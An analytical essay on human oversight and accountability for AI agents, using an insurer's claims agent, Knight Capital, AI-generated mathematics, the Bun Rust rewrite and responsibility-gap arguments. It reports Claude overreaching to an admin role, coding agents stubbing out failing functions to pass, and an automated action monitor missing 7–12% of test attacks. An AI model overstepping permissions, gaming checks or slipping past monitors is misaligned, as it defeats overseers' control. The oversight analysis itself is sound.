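An organisation also has to choose how large a decision to show a reviewer. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39% of plans for a whole task but only 3% of permission requests for single commands.

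Rejecting a plan suggests that the person has read it, but the difference does not prove that people find more errors in plans. Someone may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or has changed her mind about what she wants. A command to delete a folder is hard to judge alone because it may be routine or disastrous depending on the task, which a plan would describe.

Reviewing a plan can also be a better use of time. After a hailstorm, the claims manager could approve 200 payments one by one, or she could approve the agent's plan for all of them, which sets a price per dent and specifies which cases need an assessor. If there is a 5% chance that the plan contains a fault costing £100 per claim, and she would catch it 80% of the time, her review prevents an average loss of £800, compared with a cost of £60 for an hour of her time.

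Approving the plan won't help if the agent departs from it, so the insurer needs to check automatically that the agent's actions match what the manager approved. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices, where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automated check detected the mismatch and blocked the action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also warns that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit her inattention to win approval for risky actions. A persuasive plan would be one way to do that.

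People who face too many small requests also write their own rules for skipping them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026, compared with 97% in its August figures. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. 5% had rules allowing any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. An insurer that asks for approval too often may therefore end up with exceptions that its reviewers chose for convenience, instead of a threshold that someone is accountable for.

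Anthropic reported in February 2026 that experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops), while more experienced people did so in about 9%.

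Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, and argues that regulators should not require human approval of every action. The data fit this interpretation, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may just reflect users discovering that they could turn this off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says the same figures show that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

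About 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had the help they needed. The interruption rate therefore overstates how often people caught a mistake, and Anthropic has no measure of the mistakes they let pass.

Anthropic also notes that code suits this kind of supervision unusually well because a programmer can test it before release. The claims manager has no such test for a subsidence claim, so she may give up more than a programmer would by moving from approving claims to watching the agent.

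### Limits for decisions too fast to review

The decision at the car-hire desk takes half a second, which is too fast for a person to review under any selection rule. The insurer can only decide in advance how much the agent may do before somebody notices a fault.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because it had not set such limits. The software was ordinary automation, not AI, but it acted faster than the people watching it could respond. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

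Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the stock exchanges. The router still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the function that signalled to this code that an order was complete, without retesting the old code. In July 2012, a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, customer orders activated that server's old code, which kept sending new orders without detecting that the originals had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 small customer orders, and Knight lost over $10 million a minute.

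Senior staff saw unusually large positions building up as the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the positions appeared had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

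Knight's engineers tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but this made the fault worse by activating the old code there too. They had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

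Knight had a check that kept the price of each order within 9.5% of the best price in the market. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the opening. Even if it had, it could not have detected millions of orders at ordinary prices. Similarly, a ceiling of £5,000 per claim won't stop the insurer's agent from paying one £300 claim fifty times. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The insurer could likewise compare payments with claims, and limit total spending as well as each payment.

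Suppose the agent normally pays out £200,000 an hour, and the insurer sets an automatic stop at £300,000 for each hour. If a fault doubles every payment from the start of an hour, the stop takes effect after 45 minutes, when the agent has overpaid £150,000. A limit of £25,000 for each five-minute period would stop the agent in under four minutes, after £12,500 of overpayments. Shorter periods limit the loss more tightly, but ordinary fluctuations will exceed the limit more often.

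A delay can reduce the loss further. If the insurer holds every payment for ten minutes, it can cancel those £12,500 of overpayments before the bank sends them. Unlike a veto period, the delay doesn't require a reviewer to open each claim in time, because the automatic stop acts on the total. It would not help at the car-hire desk, where payment can't be delayed.

Making decisions reversible also changes which ones need review. If the insurer can recover 90% of an overpayment, a £2,000 error costs it £200. If the chance of an error is 0.5%, the £3 review that used to prevent £8 of loss now prevents only £0.80. The harm from a wrong refusal can be harder to undo, so the insurer could let the agent pay claims by itself but send every refusal to a person. If the agent refuses 8% of claims, refusals would use 80 of the 100 reviews available each hour.

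Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to check them all. In a sample of nearly a million actions by AI agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. However, Claude classified the actions, often without information about the wider system around the agent, and almost half of them came from software engineering.

Some limits restrict what an agent can reach, such as a *sandbox*, which isolates the agent's tools so that they can't affect anything outside it. Anthropic describes this as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability. Other limits use a second AI system to judge each action. Claude Code's automated check never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. After the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to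 asking the user for approval.

Such a check can fail as well. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were harder than normal use, but the insurer should still keep a spending limit that works even when the check is wrong.

When a stop takes effect, the manager has to take over, and the insurer can rehearse the handover. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long the person takes to acknowledge the alarm and to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. If the manager needs 20 minutes to understand the problem and the agent keeps working, it will settle another 333 claims, so it should stop first and wait for her.

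An automatic stop can also freeze payments just when policyholders most need them, such as after a real hailstorm, when claims may triple. The insurer should decide beforehand who may raise the limit and what that person must check first. If it sets the limit so high that genuine surges never reach it, a fault could run for hours before triggering the stop.

A limit on total spending works whatever caused the fault, which matters because organisations tend to guard against the fault they had last. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. The SEC found that it had not broadly considered whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

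## Sharing creative and research work

When the insurer receives a claim, it already knows that it has to decide whether to pay and how much. In creative and research work, someone first has to choose the question, which may have many good answers or none. The insurer does this kind of work when it looks for a way to reduce the number of burst-pipe claims it gets every winter.

### From framing to vouching

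The work has five stages. *Framing* means choosing the problem and deciding what would count as solving it. If the claims manager asks how to stop pipes from freezing, she will get different proposals than if she asks how to get the water turned off sooner after a burst. *Generating* produces candidates, such as a leaflet, a leak sensor or a discount for insulated pipes. *Selecting* picks the few worth pursuing, and *checking* finds out whether they work, for example by putting sensors in some houses for a winter. *Vouching* means telling other people that they can rely on the result, and answering for it if they can't. The manager does this when she tells the board that the sensors will pay for themselves.

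An AI agent can write 200 proposals in a few minutes, but any test that has to run through the winter still takes all winter. The faster the agent generates proposals, the more of the remaining work is selecting and checking them.

How much time this saves depends on the cost of a check. If a share *s* of the candidates is good, a person has to go through 1/s of them on average to find a good one. If each takes *g* hours to generate and *k* hours to check, a good result takes

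(g + k) / s hours.

Suppose one of the insurer's actuaries needs ten hours to draft a pricing rule and two hours to check it, and half her drafts are good. A good rule takes her 24 hours, 20 of them spent drafting. An AI drafts a rule in six minutes, but only one draft in ten is good. Finding a good one now takes an hour of computing and 20 hours of her checking. She no longer drafts anything, but she saves only four hours. If a computer could check each draft in 36 seconds, a good rule would take 1.1 hours and none of her time.

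A large set of weaker drafts also needs a stricter check. Suppose a check passes every good draft and 5% of the bad ones. If half of 1,000 drafts are good, about 5% of the drafts that pass are bad. If only a tenth are good, it passes 100 good drafts and 45 bad ones, so about 31% of the drafts that pass are bad.

Checking work takes far more time and effort in some fields than in others. A computer can check a fully formal proof, and a software company can rerun its tests whenever the code changes. An expert may need days to judge a research paper, and a biologist may need months in the laboratory. For a short story, the only check is what readers think of it.

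### Generating and selecting ideas

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found more promising results for people working with AI on creative tasks than on decisions. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories more highly, but those stories were also more alike, a drawback that an average of individual scores can't reveal.

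Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) later found the same narrowing in brainstorming. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* reanalysed experiments in which people had come up with ideas with or without ChatGPT. In one task, participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine people who had worked separately with ChatGPT gave their toys the same name.

This matters most to an organisation that collects many ideas to choose one. If ten employees bring the manager the same leak sensor, she has only one idea to consider, even if AI improved the writing in each proposal. She could ask them to write down their own ideas before consulting the AI, for the same reason that a reviewer should judge a claim before seeing the agent's answer.

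Choosing among ideas is hard because a good description can hide a poor idea. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas that either experts or an AI had proposed. The researchers did not know in advance which kind they would get, and each spent more than 100 hours on the project. Expert reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel at the proposal stage. Once the projects were finished, scores for the AI's ideas fell further than scores for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. Someone who selects from written proposals alone may therefore pick too many of the AI's.

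The selector can also get advice from an AI. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposed innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw both the recommendation and written reasons for it. Both groups with AI chose better than the group without it, judged against in-depth expert evaluations. The written reasons made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their choices. The AI's influence was strongest when it advised rejection. An organisation rarely finds out that it was wrong to reject an idea, since nobody there tries the idea out.

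### Three projects and their checks

Three projects from 2026 show how much depends on the way AI work can be checked. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer used Claude to translate a large program into another programming language in May. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions that people had already worked on but not yet published on.

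| Project | Who or what checked the work | What people had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's manuscripts | A computer, for about 42% of the main results | The other proofs, and whether the formal statements mean what they should |
| Sumner's translation | Existing tests, the compiler and AI reviewers; Sumner read part of the code | Any behaviour that the tests don't cover |
| The agents' research papers | Researchers who had studied the same questions | That the graders were fair to a rival approach |

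### Mathematics: proofs that a computer can check

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own repository, 42% of the results have proofs in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which the author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof so that a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before. OpenAI acknowledged that the other results could contain errors.

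If each family has one main result, about 216 results had no formal proof. If a specialist needed a month to check each one, checking them all would take that person 18 years, though the model produced them with the equivalent of about 650 hours of computing.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of their release. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Results that build on one another can fail together, so the number of manuscripts overstates the number of separate arguments behind them. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The company credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific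 American, credits outside experts with finding the error that led to the withdrawals.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Knowing how often the model produced a convincing but wrong proof would help readers decide how much to trust a proof that no computer has checked.

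Even a proof that Lean accepts establishes only the formal statement, which may not be what the author meant. For example, an old conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean with a definition of "prime" that mistakenly includes every odd number. The proof is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean will accept it because the reasoning is valid, but it doesn't prove the original conjecture.

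Somebody who knows the subject therefore still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, but this is much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, notes that for an earlier batch of ten results from OpenAI, a reader could check twelve formal statements instead of a 249-page document.

The formal proof can also differ from the one people read. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize, and published a paper and a formal proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a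 solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The result may well be correct, but readers of the paper can't assume that a computer has checked its argument.

Mathematicians also want to understand a proof so that they can use its methods elsewhere. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Opinions on the rest of the writing vary. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the manuscripts he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

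It is also unclear who framed the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model may have posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this.

When OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved part of another prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, this time it withheld the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This spares other researchers from spending months on a faulty proof, but it also prevents them from looking for faults. Publishing everything at once, by contrast, left the checking to people who had not agreed to do it.

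### Software: tests that already existed

Sumner had a better check from the start. He created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves the programmer to manage the computer's memory, and memory mistakes had caused many of its bugs. He moved it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Claude.

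The translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak. The final change added just over a million lines, an average of about 64 a minute around the clock, so he could not have read it all carefully.

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. Bun's developers had written them in a different language from Bun itself, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one version of Linux, the tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after it had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

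At least two copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of work by another copy. They saw only the code change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They once found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. When agents began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify workarounds, Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. He read the translation rules, checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and read much of the new code alongside the old.

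Sumner reports that the translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's developers had put a necessary action inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig carries out the action in every version of the program, but Rust removes the equivalent line from the version users receive, so the feature worked in test versions and sometimes failed for users. A person comparing the two lines could easily miss this too.

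Andrew Kelley (2026) argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Bun's tests missed many bugs in the old code, so they aren't enough to show that a million unreviewed lines of new code are reliable. Kelley leads the Zig project and describes a falling-out with Sumner, whose employer sells the model he used.

The objection is right about what the tests can prove, and the 19 faults show that they missed some things. But a translation only has to behave like the original, and existing tests are better at detecting differences than at finding bugs that were already there. The Rust compiler also checks the new code in ways the old code never was, although about 4% of the new code is in sections where the programmer has turned off some of the compiler's protections. Calling the code "unreviewed" is fair only if AI review doesn't count, though copies of one model may well share blind spots.

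Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the new version since June. Willison (2026), a programmer outside the company, confirmed this by inspecting his own copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. This is good evidence about everyday use but weaker evidence about rare conditions and security holes.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the work by hand. The comparison leaves out the years that Bun's developers had already spent writing tests. A company with few tests would have to write them first or accept much more on trust.

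### Research: questions with no automatic test

Kirgis and colleagues tested work for which no such check exists. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, more for experiments, and full access to a computer and the internet. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

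The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

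Yet the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but they gave up the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The agents generated good candidates but selected poorly among them, even though both finished with more than half their model budget unspent and could have tested the candidates properly.

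The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers and received plenty of criticism. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them among minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When one outside reviewing tool was more lenient than the others, both agents gave its verdict too much weight.

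Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well as the AI reviewers. This means the result doesn't show that AI can already check research better than it can produce it. To find out whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad, somebody would have to give them good papers too.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own approach to the question to defend. Some were also co-authors of the study. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, although another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues published reviews and logs so others can judge for themselves.

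Blind review by strangers would remove some of this bias, but its decisions can be inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. Someone who can generate papers with little effort could therefore keep submitting until one is accepted, and the acceptance would be weak evidence of that paper's quality.

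### Credit for good results and blame for bad ones

Someone who vouches for a result takes the blame if it is wrong. Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that when an AI does much of the work, that person does not earn equal credit if the result is right.

They reason that people earn credit for a good result through effort and skill, and generative AI reduces how much of either the user needs. But a person can deserve blame just for being careless, such as by passing on a false statement she should have checked. If the claims manager has an AI write an excellent leaflet on frozen pipes, she deserves little praise for the prose. If the leaflet tells people to thaw a pipe with a blowtorch and a house burns down, she can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't write it.

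The argument is strongest when the person only asks for a result and passes it on. It is weaker when she frames an unusual problem, rejects forty poor answers or designs a good check, because those take skill too. People credit film directors for performances they didn't give. Sumner wrote little of the new Bun, but he deserves credit for choosing the method, noticing when it was going wrong and changing it. Whether the asymmetry shrinks as AI improves depends on whether people come to value selecting and checking as highly as writing.

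OpenAI accepted a similar split for itself in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026. It wrote that claiming human authorship of proofs that an AI had generated entirely would be misleading. But it took responsibility for their correctness, since its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs.

The asymmetry also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. A researcher who discloses it may lose credit for a good paper and gain no protection if the paper is wrong. Disclosure rules work against her interests unless readers also credit careful checking.

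### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

Credit is harder to assign when other people's unpublished work may have contributed to the result. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. Its scientists had asked Claude for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched genetic databases for 21 hours, and one found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction".

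Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. He told The Irish Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

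Anthropic denied this. It said that Claude was not trained on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic had also claimed only the pattern beside the enzyme as new, acknowledging that other researchers had already identified the enzyme itself. No established evidence shows that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

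Both accounts could be true. If the pattern is in the databases, two teams could find it independently, without Anthropic copying anything. Mestre's team would then have a good claim to have found it first, and Anthropic would still have shown that its agents could find it in a day. But if the model had learned of the system from Mestre's conversations, Anthropic would not have shown this.

An outsider can't settle this from the announcement, because the scientists did not describe the exact prompts they used. A record of the prompts and the training data would help assign credit, much as a decision log helps assign blame. Anthropic's own discovery is also unfinished, because nobody has yet shown what the system does and the work has not been peer reviewed.

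Mathematicians have raised the same worry. Information Age reports that two who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) described the wider issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Researchers who decide they can't will either lose the tools' help or use the tools without sharing their best ideas.

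### Authorship in journals and under US copyright law

Scientific journals tie authorship to accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires every author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped write or critically revise it, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for its accuracy and integrity. The committee doesn't accept AI systems as authors because they can't take on that responsibility. Authors must disclose their use of AI and remain responsible for everything it produced.

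These rules work well when a researcher uses AI to help with a paper, but they are awkward when an AI has produced the whole paper. The AI can't be an author, and a person who only approves the text has not contributed enough to be one, even if she is willing to answer for it. OpenAI avoided the problem by publishing its manuscripts in its own repository.

US copyright law also requires a human author, but for a different reason. It gives authors control over copying, and it protects a work's expression but not its ideas, facts or mathematical results. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

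The court did not decide how much a person must contribute when she works with an AI. The Copyright Office had concluded in its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability*, that prompts alone, with the technology then available, do not give a user enough control over the result to make her its author. She can hold copyright in her own material where it remains visible in the result, in her changes if they are creative enough, and in her creative selection or arrangement of the AI's output.

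If the claims manager publishes the AI's leaflet on frozen pipes unchanged, a competitor can probably copy the text freely. If she rewrites half of it and arranges it around her own drawings, the insurer can protect her contributions. Checking every fact would make the leaflet safer but not make her its author, because copyright protects creative expression, not the care taken over accuracy.

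## Deciding in advance who is answerable

Unlike a medical paper's author, the claims manager has to answer for work she contributed almost nothing to, because her name goes on letters about files she hasn't read. If the insurer wants her name to mean something, it has to decide in advance who will answer for each part of the arrangement, and choose people who have some control over that part.

### Control and knowledge in 18 seconds

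Moral responsibility usually depends on control and knowledge. A person meets the control condition if she could have changed the outcome, and the knowledge condition if she understood enough about what she was doing. Ignorance excuses her only if she isn't to blame for it. A reviewer who approves a claim with a forged receipt while watching a film isn't excused, because she could have known that the receipt was forged.

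When the insurer's five reviewers check every simple claim, each gets 200 claims an hour, or 18 seconds per claim. A reviewer can refuse any claim, but she has less control than she seems to because she can't examine them all carefully. If she spent three minutes on each of ten suspicious claims, she would have about 9.5 seconds for each of the other 190.

Whether she meets the knowledge condition depends on the error. In 18 seconds she can see that a £300 windscreen has become a £3,000 payment, but she can't compare a receipt with the garage's other invoices and discover that it is forged. Her employer can fairly ask why she missed the extra zero. It can fairly blame her for missing the forgery only if something she could see in that time should have made her stop. Even for visible errors, one miss is little evidence of carelessness, since a careful reviewer who catches 80% of them misses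 one in five.

She may still be to blame for her silence if she knows that 18 seconds is too short and keeps approving claims without telling anyone, because speaking up is within her control. The person who set the pace met both conditions for that decision, because anyone can work out the time per claim by dividing the reviewers' time by the number of claims.

A reviewer who sees only the agent's summary is in an even weaker position. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark each object as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but Sparrow asks whether anyone can hold him responsible for it if the display was wrong. The same doubt applies to a reviewer who approves a refusal because the summary lists the policy as lapsed.

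### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only if she has four things:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button with no connection to the system gives her none, and neither does an "object" button for a payment that has already gone out.
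- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough to recognise the risk and to choose an action that reduces it. She doesn't need to know everything.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of claims she clears has a reason to want something else.

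Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On their account, someone is effective at oversight if and only if she is morally responsible for it and has fitting intentions. If they are right, the insurer can't consistently blame a reviewer for missing an error while saying she had no real chance of catching it.

With 18 seconds per claim, the reviewer has causal power over each payment but lacks epistemic access to most kinds of error. After a few hundred nearly identical files, she may lose self-control as well. Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure can also remove causal power, for example when a person has only a split second to overrule the system.

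Speed doesn't always excuse people, though. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when a worker sees that a factory robot is about to injure someone and hits the stop button by reflex. The worker recognises the danger at once, whereas half a second at the car-hire desk is too short even to see that a charge is odd.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power and knowledge is enough, because the answer varies between settings. The insurer can use planted errors to set its own standard. If reviewers with 18 seconds catch most of the extra zeros but hardly any of the forged receipts, the insurer can hold them accountable for the zeros they miss and find another way to catch forgeries.

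The purpose of the review matters too. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study that involved a drone crash, recommends that designers give people who are there to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes both knowledge and a real chance to intervene. Limited knowledge and influence may matter less for people who are there mainly to improve performance. The insurer could accept a quick glance from someone who only polishes the wording of letters, but not from someone who is supposed to prevent wrongful refusals.

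Holding a reviewer accountable can make her more careful, but Sterz and colleagues suggest that if she has to write a report every time she overrules the agent, she may let doubtful decisions stand. The insurer could reduce this pressure by also asking her to explain a random sample of her approvals.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

When the reviewer doesn't meet the conditions for blame, it is natural to look for someone else who does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines there is nobody. Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons. Their arguments combine as follows:

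1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it.
2. The people who build a learning machine lack that control and knowledge for some of the harm it does.
3. So do the people who put it to use, especially when it acts too fast for them to supervise.
4. The machine can't deserve blame itself.
5. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that such machines do.

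Matthias starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator can control the machine because the manufacturer has explained in the manual what it will do. If she burns down her house with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This way of assigning responsibility fails when a machine changes its own rules while it works, because no one can write a manual that describes what it will do next.

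Matthias's example is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. The system learns by trial and error, so its designers have to permit some mistakes. He adds that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or that handles too many variables too quickly.

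An AI agent that stops learning after release doesn't fit this description exactly. But nobody can predict what it will do with every file, so a version of premises 2 and 3 still applies.

In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. He argues that its programmers aren't to blame if they warned of its limits, or if it learned to make choices they could not foresee, much as parents aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. In his view, the commander isn't to blame either, because he did not choose the target. Nor can the aircraft be responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, and a machine that can't suffer can't be punished.

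Matthias thinks that society can't do without learning machines and must change its moral practice and its laws. Sparrow, however, concludes that nobody should use autonomous weapons, because someone must be able to answer for every death in war. If nobody can, using these weapons is unfair to the victims, and also to the commander if the army blames him or her anyway.

### Replies to the argument

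Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the replies by whether people doubt that responsibility gaps exist, accept them without much concern, or accept them and worry. People also reject different parts of the argument, which affects what the insurer should do.

**Existing practices can cope.** Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap, because he sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim, people can demand reasons, correct the agent, apologise and change how the insurer works. This in effect rejects premise 1 as a complete account of responsibility, because people can respond to harm in many ways besides blame.

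But correcting an agent isn't the same as finding someone who deserves blame. A family that spent a weekend without shelter may still want to know whose fault it was. If the practice becomes so flexible that someone can always be blamed, the blame may fall on people who had no control, which is the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

**Responsibility traces back to the people who chose the speed.** On this view, premise 3 is false. An operations director who lets the agent decide 1,000 claims an hour controls whether it works at that rate, even though she can't control each decision. She can also predict roughly how many claims will be wrong, though not which ones. In the example where reviewers read a random tenth of the claims, about 9.2 errors an hour reach policyholders, or some 18,000 in a year of 40-hour weeks.

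*Closing the Responsibility Gap* (Gong, 2025) proposes that when nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should fall mainly on people whose voluntary actions made the situation uncontrolled and who expected to benefit personally from it. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* answers Sparrow by placing responsibility within the military chain of command. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that when an AI agent deletes a company's live systems, people have already defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

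Matthias anticipated part of this when he wrote that an average success rate doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. He is right that the director did not choose to refuse a particular family's claim, but policyholders can still blame her for choosing to expose them to a known risk, if that risk was unreasonable. Sparrow accepts a similar view of existing weapons. He compares them to artillery, where an officer who orders the guns to fire accepts that some shells will miss. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails only once a machine really chooses its own targets.

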